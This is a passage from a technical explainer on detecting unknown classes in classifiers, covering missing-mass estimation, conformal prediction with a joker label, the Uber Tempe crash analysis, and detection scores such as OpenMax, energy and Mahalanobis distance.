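Patients can have conditions that are not on a classifier's list, whereas ImageNet's pictures were chosen to fit a list. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied skin cases that medical assistants had photographed at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. An earlier system could distinguish 26 of the most common conditions, which made up about 80% of cases. The other 20% were spread over hundreds of conditions. The study's data included 199 of these rarer conditions, some with only one case.

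If a classifier must choose one of the 26 common conditions, its accuracy on all patients cannot exceed 80%. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of patients with those conditions. Among 1,000 patients, it would mislabel 80 of the 800 with common conditions and all 200 with other conditions. Its overall accuracy would be 72%, and missing labels would cause 71% of its errors.

These conditions are missing mainly because they are rare. If about 200 conditions share 20% of cases, each accounts for about one case in a thousand on average. Guha Roy and colleagues required at least 100 cases before they treated a condition as known. They report that earlier attempts to teach classifiers the rare conditions, by rebalancing the training data or using methods designed for few examples, had not improved results much. Those methods also need some examples, so they cannot prepare a classifier for a condition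 that never appears in training.

The 20% figure is the share of cases from unknown classes, not a measured rate of wrong diagnoses. A system that can decline to answer could pass some of these cases to a doctor. The share also depends on the patients. A second, unlabelled collection came mostly from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand and had a higher proportion of cancers, so the same list of 26 conditions could leave out a larger or smaller share of its cases.

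### Leaving out one activity at a time

The skin data show how often unknown classes can arise, but not how often a classifier would detect them. In *Hi-OSCAR*, McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues (2025) tested detection in activity recognition, with an experiment similar to the bicycle ride example. They recorded people doing 19 activities with sensors on the lower back and forearm. They then left out one activity at a time, trained a classifier on the other 18 and tested whether it could identify the missing activity as unfamiliar.

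Their classifier, Hi-OSCAR, arranges the known activities in a tree by repeatedly joining the two most similar groups. At each fork, softmax divides 100% between two branches. The classifier multiplies the shares along the path to each activity and provisionally chooses the activity with the largest product. It then measures its uncertainty at each fork on that path using *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

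An even split between two branches has an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06. If the average entropy along the path is too high, the classifier rejects the input. It can also report the fork where it became uncertain. For example, it might describe an unknown activity as similar to cycling and running, which is more useful than "unknown" alone.

AUROC was 88.7% when cycling was the missing activity, 59.7% for car travel, 52.4% for walking and 29.5% for running. The result for running is worse than guessing, so a threshold on this score would reject many known activities before it rejected most runs. Performance on the 18 known activities was similar whichever activity was missing, so testing only on known activities would not have shown which missing activities were hardest to detect.

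Whether a tracker notices a missing activity depends on the detection method as well as the activity. McCarthy and colleagues point out that the activities with the lowest scores all had similar activities among the known classes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because another method, OpenNet, reached an AUROC of 73.1% on running with the same feature extractor design. Hi-OSCAR did much better than OpenNet on cycling. Hi-OSCAR relied mainly on acceleration at the back and arm, while OpenNet made more use of rotation at the back.

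The experiment cannot show how often these activities would occur in a tracker's daily use, because the researchers chose what to record and what to leave out. The results also varied considerably between groups of participants, with a standard deviation in AUROC of 14 percentage points for running.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental automated driving system was controlling the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The system had labels for pedestrians and bicyclists but none for a person pushing a bicycle. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a more complicated explanation for the crash than the open-set error that this missing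 label might suggest.

The system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its label. For example, the usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the system ignored the object's previous positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

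The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its labels and predictions then changed as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
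| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the system relabelled the pedestrian, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the system to use her movement again, it assumed the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it recognised an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm. By then, the system could not avoid a crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

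The system had a class for pedestrians, so the woman was an unusual example of a known class. Even the correct label would not have given the system the right goal, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. If the system had labelled her a pedestrian continuously, it might still have predicted her path from her movement. The NTSB's account is not entirely clear about why the system never labelled her a pedestrian. One passage attributes this to her position away from a crosswalk, while the later analysis treats recognising pedestrians and predicting jaywalking as separate limitations.

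The "other" label was a form of rejection, but it did not make the car safer. Treating an unknown object as stationary is reasonable for a box in the road but dangerous for a person crossing it, so a system that detects an unknown class still needs a safe way to respond.

A label for people pushing bicycles might have helped if the system had applied it consistently, but Uber instead revised the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed and to allow for jaywalking. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the results of Uber's simulation using sensor data from the crash. The revised software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. These are Uber's own results, and they do not show how much each change helped because the software included other changes too.

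The missing label was at most a contributing factor. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

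## How likely is the next input to belong to an unseen class?

A developer can estimate what share of future inputs will belong to classes missing from the data, even without knowing what those classes are. The estimate is the number of classes that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of inputs in the data. If the tracker's maker logs and labels 1,000 trips, and 12 activities appear once each, about 1.2% of future trips should belong to activities missing from the log. This works only if future trips resemble the logged ones.

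### Why more data rarely completes the list

Suppose 91% of trips are common activities such as walking and driving. The other 9% are spread over the fifty one-in-a-thousand activities from the earlier example, 300 more that each make up one in 10,000, and 1,000 that each make up one in 100,000. An activity with share $p$ is absent from $n$ random trips with probability $(1-p)^n$, which gives these expected values:

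| Trips logged | Activities still missing | Share of future trips from missing activities |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,280 | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,015 | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 368 | 0.4% |

After $n$ trips, the log includes most activities that are much more common than one in $n$, but is missing most of the much rarer ones. Logging ten times as many trips mainly adds activities up to about ten times rarer, and a long tail has still rarer ones. A million trips would complete this list only because the example stops at one in 100,000, and a real maker does not know where the tail ends.

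Label sets for living things can contain thousands of classes. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding et al., 2026) uses a plant dataset with 1,081 classes and a wildlife dataset with 8,142. Even these include only species that someone photographed and labelled.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The obvious estimate of a class's frequency, its share of the examples, leaves no probability for classes that have not appeared, because the shares add up to 100%, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out. Statisticians call the total probability of these unseen classes the *missing mass*. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on estimating it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and Good published their method in 1953.

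Pick one of the $n$ logged trips and pretend that it arrived after all the others. It would have been the first of its activity only if that activity appears nowhere else in the log. If $M_1$ activities appear exactly once, this is true of $M_1$ of the $n$ trips, so the estimated chance that the next trip belongs to a new activity is

$$\frac{M_1}{n}$$

With 12 such activities in 1,000 trips, the estimate is 1.2%.

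The algebra gives the same answer. If activity $j$ has probability $p_j$, the expected missing mass is the sum, over all activities, of the chance that the activity is absent from the log and then comes next:

$$E[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^n$$

An activity appears exactly once with probability $n p_j (1-p_j)^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ trips could be the one. Adding these probabilities and dividing by $n$ gives

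$$E\left[\frac{M_1}{n}\right] = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^{n-1}$$

Only the exponent differs, so on average $M_1/n$ equals the missing mass of a log one trip shorter. It therefore overestimates the missing mass slightly, by less than $1/n$. In the example with 1,350 rare activities, about 55 activities should appear exactly once in a log of 1,000 trips, which gives the 5.5% in the table.

Dropping rare classes raises the chance of an unknown class, which can be calculated in the same way. Suppose the maker removes every activity with only one recording, and seven activities appear twice in the full log. A trip treated as the last arrival then has no label if its activity appears once or twice in the full log. That is true of $12 + 2 \times 7 = 26$ trips, so the chance rises from 1.2% to 2.6%.

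The estimate can also help a maker decide whether to collect more data. Biologists use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new classes will appear if the sample grows by a fraction $t$:

$$t M_1 - t^2 M_2 + t^3 M_3 - \dots$$

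Here $M_k$ is the number of classes seen exactly $k$ times. Suppose five activities appear three times and three appear four times. For 500 more trips, $t$ is 0.5 and the formula predicts about five new activities, slightly fewer than the six expected if new activities kept appearing on 1.2% of trips. The formula becomes unstable when $t$ exceeds 1, because the powers of $t$ then grow and give huge weights to the common classes.

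#### When the estimate is unreliable

For a log of 1,000 trips, the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points. This follows from *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), which puts the worst-case expected squared error between $0.6080/n$ and $0.6179/n$ for $n$ observations. The error is that large only when activities seen once or twice make up most of the log. With the tracker's 12 activities seen once and seven seen twice, it is closer to half a percentage point.

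A small absolute error can still be a large relative one. If all 1,000 trips are walks and drives, $M_1$ and the estimate are both zero, even if one trip in 50,000 is a balloon flight. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every possible distribution.

In a small sample, a single observation can change the estimate substantially. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers fifteen times. The answers have six distinct meanings, three of which appear once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%. The true value is 21%, but one more or one fewer meaning that appeared only once would have moved the estimate by almost seven points. The paper's correction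 moves an estimate towards 50%, and moves it further when the estimate depends heavily on meanings that appear once. Here it gives 20.4%, which is closer to the truth, but it would have increased the error if the true value had been below 20%. In the paper's simulations, the correction performed about as well as the ordinary estimate of missing mass.

The formula also doesn't work on data collected class by class. In ImageNet, no class appears only once, so the estimate is zero no matter how often a camera app's photos would show something new. The formula fails too if annotators can use only the tracker's two labels, because then they couldn't log a third activity.

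### What unseen classes do to a coverage guarantee

The Good-Turing estimate gives the rate at which inputs from new classes appear, but does not identify which inputs they are. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines it with *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s. A conformal classifier returns a set of labels instead of a single one. The designer chooses an error level $\alpha$, such as 10%, and the set contains the correct label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This probability is called *coverage*. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) emphasises that the method uses the designer's existing model rather than replacing it.

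In a simple version for the two-label tracker, the maker sets aside 99 labelled trips that the network did not train on. For each trip, the maker computes how badly the correct label fits, for example one minus its softmax share. For a new trip, the tracker takes each label and counts how many of the 99 trips fit their own labels at least as badly as the new trip fits that label. That count plus one, divided by 100, is the label's *p-value*, and the set includes every label whose p-value exceeds $\alpha$.

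The bicycle ride got 12% for walking and 88% for driving. If two of the 99 trips fit their own labels at least as badly as the ride fits "walking", and 40 fit at least as badly as it fits "driving", the p-values are 3% and 41%. At $\alpha = 10\%$ the set is {driving}. It could not have contained "cycling", regardless of the p-values, because the tracker never tried that label.

The coverage guarantee assumes that the calculation includes every possible label. Theorem 1 of Xie and colleagues gives the coverage when the method tries only the labels in the data. If $P(\text{new})$ is the chance that the next label is new, then

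$$1 - \alpha - P(\text{new}) \;\leq\; \text{coverage} \;\leq\; \min\left(1 - \alpha + \tfrac{1}{n+1},\; 1 - P(\text{new})\right)$$

The last term caps coverage, because a set of old labels is always wrong when the true label is new. With 1,000 trips, a 1.2% chance of a new activity and a target of 90%, coverage lies between 88.8% and 90.1%, at most 1.2 percentage points below the target. If 30% of inputs had new labels, coverage could not exceed 70%.

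To show how bad this can get, Xie and colleagues use a *Dirichlet process*, a standard model of data in which new classes never stop appearing. After $n$ examples, the next one has a new label with probability

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + n}$$

and otherwise copies the label of a randomly chosen earlier example. The constant $\theta$ controls how quickly new labels appear. When $\theta$ equals $n$, half of the next inputs have new labels, so sets with a nominal 90% guarantee have at most 50% coverage.

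The tracker's log is a milder case. Setting $\theta$ near 12 reproduces its 1.2% chance of a new activity after 1,000 trips. Under this model the chance falls to about 0.12% after 10,000 trips and 0.012% after 100,000, but never reaches zero. Each tenfold increase in the number of trips adds about 28 new activities.

### Testing whether a label is new

Xie and colleagues restore the guarantee by testing the hypothesis that the next label is new. Their simplest test has the p-value

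$$\frac{M_1 + 1}{n + 1}$$

To see where this comes from, suppose the next trip does belong to a new activity. The log and the new trip then make $n + 1$ trips, of which $M_1 + 1$ are the only example of their activity. If every order of arrival is equally likely, the chance that one of those $M_1 + 1$ trips comes last is $(M_1+1)/(n+1)$. For the tracker, this is 13/1,001, or 1.3%. Xie and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better if it uses only the class counts and no random numbers.

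This test gives every trip the same p-value. If the designer tolerates missing a new activity on 2% of all trips, the tracker can ignore new activities altogether. If the limit is 1%, it has to allow for a new activity on every trip.

A version that uses the input's features can treat trips differently:

1. The designer trains a model of what familiar trips look like, using only activities that appear at least twice in the log. The model gives each trip a familiarity score.
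2. The tracker scores the new trip and the 12 trips that are the only example of their activity.
3. It counts how many of the 12 look at least as familiar as the new trip, adds one and divides by 1,001.

Suppose two of the 12 look at least as familiar as a motorway drive, while nine look at least as familiar as a bicycle ride, an activity that is not in the log. The p-values are 0.3% for the drive and 1.0% for the ride. With a limit of 0.5%, the tracker rules out a new activity for the drive but not for the ride.

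The single trips stand in for activities that have not appeared yet, which is a clever use of data that designers often throw away. But the tracker can stay within its limit and still miss many trips from new activities. When the tracker ranks a trip from a new activity with the 12 single trips by familiarity, the trip is equally likely to take any of the 13 places. With a limit of 0.5%, the tracker rules out a new activity if the trip takes one of the top five places, so it misses 5/13, or 38%, of trips from new activities. These misses are only 0.5% of all trips, so the test stays within the limit.

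Better features do not change the 38%, but they make familiar trips easier to recognize, so the tracker has to allow for a new activity on fewer of them. To miss fewer new activities, the designer has to lower the limit. At a limit of 0.2%, the tracker would miss 2/13 of them, or 15%, but it would also raise more false alarms, which is a serious problem when almost 99% of trips belong to activities already in the log.

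### Adding a joker to the set

When the tracker cannot rule out a new label, it adds a "joker" to the prediction set, a symbol that stands for every label absent from the data. The designer divides the error level $\alpha$ into three parts, $\alpha_{\text{class}}$, $\alpha_{\text{unseen}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{seen}}$. For each input, the method then works as follows:

1. Build an ordinary conformal set from the known labels, with error level $\alpha_{\text{class}}$.
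2. Test whether the label is new. If the p-value is above $\alpha_{\text{unseen}}$, a new label remains possible.
3. Test whether the label has appeared before. If the p-value is above $\alpha_{\text{seen}}$, a known label remains possible.
4. If only a known label remains possible, return the ordinary set. If only a new label remains possible, return just the joker. Otherwise, return the ordinary set with the joker added.

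An error requires at least one of the three parts to fail, so the total error probability is at most the sum of their error probabilities. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the tracker's designer might give 9.5% to the ordinary set, 0.5% to the test for a new label and nothing to the test for an old one. The motorway drive then gets {driving}, and the bicycle ride gets {driving, joker}. The bicycle ride's set is less useful than "cycling", but it no longer excludes the right answer.

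The test for an old label matters only when new labels are very common. It uses the class counts to test each possible number of earlier appearances. If the log contains 450 walks and no activity with 451 trips, the p-value for "this activity has appeared 450 times" is 451/1,001, or 45%, so the tracker cannot rule out, for any trip, that the activity is a known one.

Xie and colleagues choose the three-way split automatically by trying different splits on held-out data and penalising large sets and unnecessary jokers. This makes the sets more informative, but the proof assumes a split fixed in advance, so only experiments support choosing it automatically.

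### Results on simulated data and faces

In the simulations, Xie and colleagues drew 2,000 labelled examples from a Dirichlet process, varied $\theta$ from 0 to 1,000, and aimed for 90% coverage. At $\theta = 1{,}000$, a third of test inputs have new labels, so ordinary conformal sets cannot exceed 67% coverage. The joker method met or exceeded the target throughout. Using features with class counts produced considerably fewer jokers than using class counts alone.

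They also tested on real data, using CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and treated each person as a class. They took all the photographs of 2,000 randomly chosen people, used an existing face recognition network to turn each face into a list of features, and classified it by its five nearest neighbours. They aimed for 80% coverage, varied the number of labelled photographs from 2,000 to 6,000, and averaged the results over 1,000 test photographs in each of 20 runs.

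The joker method reached 80% coverage at every number of labelled photographs tested, but ordinary conformal prediction fell short when there were few. A rough calculation shows why. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so the 2,000 people have about 40,000 in total. If everyone had the same number, labelling 2,000 photographs at random would leave about 37% of test photographs showing someone with no labelled example, so the ordinary method could not exceed 63% coverage. With 6,000 labelled photographs, the share would be about 5%, which is within the 20% error allowance.

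The researchers drew the labelled and test photographs from the same collection, so the experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. But a joker counts as correct for any new person, so 80% coverage does not mean the system recognised 80% of the faces.

Coverage is also an average over all inputs, so it can hide poor results on rare classes. Liu, Huang and Ong, in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, report that standard methods tend to include the correct label more often than required for common classes and less often than required for rare ones. On CelebA, the joker method had higher coverage than the ordinary one for people with no more than one labelled photograph, but the theorem does not guarantee this. A guarantee for each class would need examples of that class. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) acknowledges that its own bound does not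 apply to a class with no labelled examples in the data used to set the thresholds.

### When the world changes

All of these guarantees require *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the logged trips and the next trip is equally likely. This holds when trips are sampled at random from an unchanging population, but not when a log of spring trips is followed by a winter of skiing.

Suppose a company starts renting out electric scooters after the maker has finished the log, and scooter rides soon make up 8% of trips. The log still has 12 activities that appear only once, so the Good-Turing estimate stays at 1.2%. Those 12 trips gave a fair estimate of how often people did existing activities that the log missed, but they contain no information about an activity that did not yet exist. If scooter rides look like familiar car trips, the tracker will leave out the joker. Even if it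 keeps 90% coverage on all other trips, its overall coverage falls to about 83%.

The loss of coverage can be much larger, even without a new class. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied conformal prediction to five models that predict whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. On test patients from the original dataset, four of the five met the 90% coverage target. On patients from another dataset, coverage fell to between 21% and 25%. Choosing one of the two possible labels at random would have covered about 50%.

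Xie and colleagues therefore distinguish an *unseen label* from an *outlier*. An input with an unseen label comes from the same distribution as the data, but its class has not appeared yet. An outlier comes from a different distribution. It may belong to a new class, like the scooter ride, or to a known one, like a drive recorded by a faulty sensor. The number of classes with only one example can help predict how often unseen labels will occur, but not how often outliers will.

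The bicycle ride has an unseen label if the maker logged a random sample of customers' trips and happened to record no cycling. If the maker instead recruited only commuters who drive to work, the ride is an outlier, and the 1.2% is not a reliable guide to how often customers cycle.

Detecting outliers requires some information about the new conditions. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) allows the training and test distributions to differ and uses unlabelled test inputs alongside the labelled training data. The tracker's maker could compare customers' recent recordings with the old log in the same way. But to update the estimate of new activities, someone would have to label a new random sample of trips and recount the activities that appear only once.

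## How can a trained classifier's outputs reveal an unknown class?

Counting the activities that appear once in a log shows how often new ones will turn up, but a tracker also has to identify which trips involve them. The least computationally demanding way is to calculate a detection score from the numbers a trained classifier produces while choosing a label. Lu and colleagues call such methods *post hoc* if they do not also learn from the test inputs. Post hoc methods require no retraining, but they can use only the information that the network has kept.

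A network's last hidden layer turns the input into a list of *features*, and its final layer combines those features into one logit per class. Scores for detecting unknown classes use the logits, the features, or both.

### Open space risk

Many detection methods start from the idea that a label is less trustworthy far from the examples that taught it. Scheirer and colleagues expressed this as a quantity to minimise. Let $f(x)$ be 1 wherever the classifier gives a certain label and 0 elsewhere. Let $S$ be a large ball containing the class's training examples, and let $O$ be the "open space", the part of the ball far from known data. The open space risk is

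$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}$$

This risk is the share of the labelled region that lies in open space. Suppose the tracker labels everything above 17.5 km/h as "driving", the fastest drive in its training data reached 130 km/h, and $S$ extends to 1,000 km/h. The label then covers a range of 982.5 km/h, of which 870 km/h is in open space, so the risk is 89%.

The justification is the principle of indifference: far from all the data, there is no reason to prefer one label to another. But a classifier could keep the risk low by giving the label to almost nothing, so the full objective adds the error on the training data, $R_E$:

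$$\min_f \; R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much training error to accept in exchange for a smaller labelled territory. Scheirer and colleagues measured $R_E$ with the inverse of the *F-measure*, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted inputs that are right) and recall (the share of the class's inputs that the classifier accepts). They chose this over accuracy because a classifier that rejects almost everything can still be highly accurate. For example, a classifier that finds one of 100 positive examples and correctly rejects 100,000 negative ones is 99.9% accurate but has an F-measure of about 2%.

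#### The 1-vs-set machine

The first method built on this objective modifies a linear *support vector machine* (SVM), which separates two groups of examples with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. A standard SVM gives the label to everything on the positive side, however far away. If the training data fit in a ball of radius $r$ and the outer ball has radius $R$, the open space risk is about $1 - (r/R)^d$ with $d$ features. With two features and an outer ball ten times as wide, the risk is about 99%.

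The *1-vs-set machine* adds a second boundary parallel to the first and gives the label only to inputs in the slab between them:

1. Train an ordinary SVM and compute how far each training example lies from its boundary.
2. Place the second boundary at the positive example furthest from the first.
3. Move both boundaries in or out to minimise a combination of slab risk and training error.
4. Fine-tune each boundary with a user-set "pressure", which controls how far it extends into the space nearby.

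The slab risk includes $w/w^+ + w^+/w$, where $w$ is the slab's width and $w^+$ is the width needed to hold the positive examples. The sum is lowest, at 2, when the two widths are equal. Doubling or halving the slab's width from there raises the sum to 2.5, so the formula penalises labelling too much or too little space as positive.

For the tracker, a slab from 17.5 to 130 km/h would exclude an airliner at 850 km/h but still include the bicycle ride at 30 km/h, because a slab limits only one direction. A recording could have 80 pedal strokes a minute or 8,000 and still fall inside the slab. Scheirer and colleagues assign the slab zero risk in the limit, because its share of the ball approaches zero as the ball grows. But their definition of open space risk divides by the labelled territory, not the whole ball, so the slab's risk approaches 100% whenever there are at least two features.

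The slab improved results. In one test, each machine learned a class from 70 photographs of it and 14 from each of five other classes. It then had to find 30 new examples of the class mixed with 435 photographs from 87 other classes. Across this test and a larger one, the 1-vs-set machines had significantly higher F-measures than ordinary linear SVMs in all but one comparison. Their advantage may be partly due to the choice of pictures, since the positive and negative test photographs came from different collections.

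### OpenMax

In 2016, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, by Bendale and Boult, brought the idea to neural networks. Their method, OpenMax, replaces softmax with a function that has an extra output for "unknown". A familiar object produces a typical pattern of logits across all the classes, so OpenMax measures how far an image's logits are from that pattern. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales. An image evolved to get a high "hammerhead" score may lack the rest of the pattern.

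Preparation requires only the training data:

1. For each class, average the logit lists of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure the distance from each of these examples to the average.
3. Fit a *Weibull distribution* to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

The choice of a Weibull distribution is based on extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate rare floods from past high-water marks. The fitted curve gives the probability $F(d)$ that an input at distance $d$ from the class average is too far away to belong to the class.

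For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and reduces the top $m$. It multiplies the logit of the class in place $i$ by

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{m-i}{m}\,F_i(d_i)$$

(The paper's printed formula has $1 - F$ in place of $F$, which would penalise inputs close to the average, but its text describes the version given here.) OpenMax adds up the amounts removed from the logits to get a logit for "unknown", then applies softmax to all the logits, including this new one. It rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

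Suppose a three-label classifier produces the logits (5, 1, 0), and the input is far enough from the averages of the top two classes that $F$ is 90% for both. With $m = 3$, OpenMax multiplies the first logit by 0.4 and the second by 0.7, which gives (2, 0.7, 0). It adds the amounts removed, 3 and 0.3, to get a logit of 3.3 for "unknown", which then has a probability of 72%. Ordinary softmax would have given the top class 97.6%.

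The rule gives odd results when logits are low. With the same values of $F$, the logits (1, −3, −4) give "unknown" only 31%, although the evidence for every known class is weaker. This happens because multiplying a negative logit by 0.7 raises it, and the smaller top logit contributes less to "unknown". The final threshold would reject this input only if set above 63%, the top class's probability.

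Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on the unknown probability limits open space risk, measured in the space of logits. For the tracker, this threshold rejects the airliner, because its logits are very different from those of a real drive. But if the network responds only to speed, a bicycle ride at 30 km/h has the same logits as a drive at 30 km/h. The theorem limits the size of the region labelled "driving" but cannot exclude the ride from it. Bendale and Boult expect trouble with unknown classes closely related to known ones, such as a new species of shark.

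OpenMax was tested on AlexNet, an early network for ImageNet, with 50,000 photographs of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 artificial images evolved or optimised to fool networks. It handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3% of the total, and 9,847 more than AlexNet without a threshold. Its F-measure was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine using the same logits. OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting the artificial images, which made up half of the inputs to be rejected, so its gain on photographs of unknown classes alone may have been smaller.

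Many later methods dropped this approach because it required extra computation, according to *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023). Thresholds on softmax probabilities remained common, while other researchers used the logits instead.

### Scores from the logits

The three simplest scores need no distances or fitted curves. The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the largest softmax share, the usual baseline in this research. *MaxLogit* is the largest logit. The *energy* score, named after a quantity in physics, combines all the logits:

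$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

(Researchers define energy itself with a minus sign, so familiar inputs have low energy.) The pair of inputs that softmax could not distinguish shows what each score recovers:

| Score | Logits (5, 1, 0) | Logits (1, −3, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| MaxLogit | 5 | 1 |
| Energy | 5.02 | 1.02 |

MaxLogit and energy preserve the difference of 4 in the overall logit level, which MSP discards. A threshold of 3 on either score would therefore accept the first input and reject the second.

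Energy equals MaxLogit minus the logarithm of MSP, so energy and MaxLogit nearly agree when one class clearly wins. They differ most when many classes tie. The logits (5, 5, 5) have a MaxLogit of 5 and an energy of 6.1, so they rank as more familiar than (5, 1, 0) by energy, even though their MSP is only 33%. Energy's higher score suits novelty rejection because an input that resembles three known classes may still belong to one of them.

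The argument for energy rests on reading $e^{z_y}$ as proportional to the joint probability of an input and the label $y$. Summing these terms over all labels would then give a value proportional to the probability of the input itself, an ideal measure of familiarity. Cross-entropy does not support that reading, because it does not depend on the overall level of the logits.

Raw logits still work better than softmax shares in many experiments. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the size of the features. Earlier researchers found that inputs from unknown classes tend to produce smaller features, which shrink the logits. If the logits (5, 1, 0) all shrink to a fifth of their size, MaxLogit falls from 5 to 1 and MSP from 97.6% to 55%. Both scores fall, but MSP compresses large differences among confident predictions.

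Under plain gradient descent, the overall level of the logits may carry less information than the table suggests. Cross-entropy pushes the correct logit up by as much as it pushes the others down in total, so its gradient never changes the sum of the final layer's class weights. Weight decay shrinks that sum towards zero. After long training, the logits therefore have nearly the same sum for every input, and a network that produces (5, 1, 0) for one input would not produce (1, −3, −4) for another.

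MaxLogit can still have an advantage in such a network. Suppose the labels are "husky", "malamute" and "teapot", and a photograph of a husky gets the logits (6, 5, −11), while an unknown animal gets (3, −1, −2). Both sets add up to zero. MSP is 73% for the husky and 97.6% for the unknown animal, so a threshold on MSP would reject the husky first. A threshold on MaxLogit would reject the unknown animal first, because confusion between two similar breeds barely affects MaxLogit. This advantage disappears when there are only two labels and their logits always have the same total, because a higher top logit then always means a wider gap. All three scores therefore put the tracker's recordings in the same order.

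### Scores from the features

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features $h$ lie from the average $\mu_k$ of each class, taking into account how much the features normally vary:

$$S_{\text{Mah}} = -\min_k \,(h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances and correlations of the features within classes. Suppose a tracker's features are speed and pedal strokes per minute. Drives average 30 km/h with a standard deviation of 25, and vibration makes the leg sensor's reading vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 2. A motorway drive at 120 km/h is 90 units from the average, while a bicycle ride at 30 km/h with 80 strokes a minute is 80 units away. In standard deviations, the drive is 3.6 away and the ride is 40, so a detector using this score rejects the ride first.

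This calculation assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud. Drives may instead form two groups, one in town at around 30 km/h and one on motorways at around 110. Their average is then 70 km/h, and a train at that speed would seem more typical than any actual drive. A *nearest-neighbour* score avoids the problem by using the distance to individual training examples:

$$S_{\text{kNN}} = -\lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

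Here $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training example. If the logged drives were at 28, 30, 32, 108, 110 and 112 km/h, the train's second-nearest neighbour is 38 km/h away, while the second-nearest neighbour of a new drive at 31 km/h is 1 km/h away. Computing the score requires storing the training features and searching them for every input. Designers often scale all feature lists to the same magnitude first, which discards the differences in magnitude that may help MaxLogit.

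Both distances respond to any unusual feature, relevant or not, so the tracker may reject a drive on cobbles along with the bicycle ride.

*Virtual-logit matching* (ViM) combines features and logits. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. For a new input, it measures the length $r$ of whatever part of the features lies outside those directions, and multiplies it by a constant $c$ to get a logit for an imaginary extra class:

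$$p_{\text{unknown}} = \frac{e^{c r}}{e^{c r} + e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

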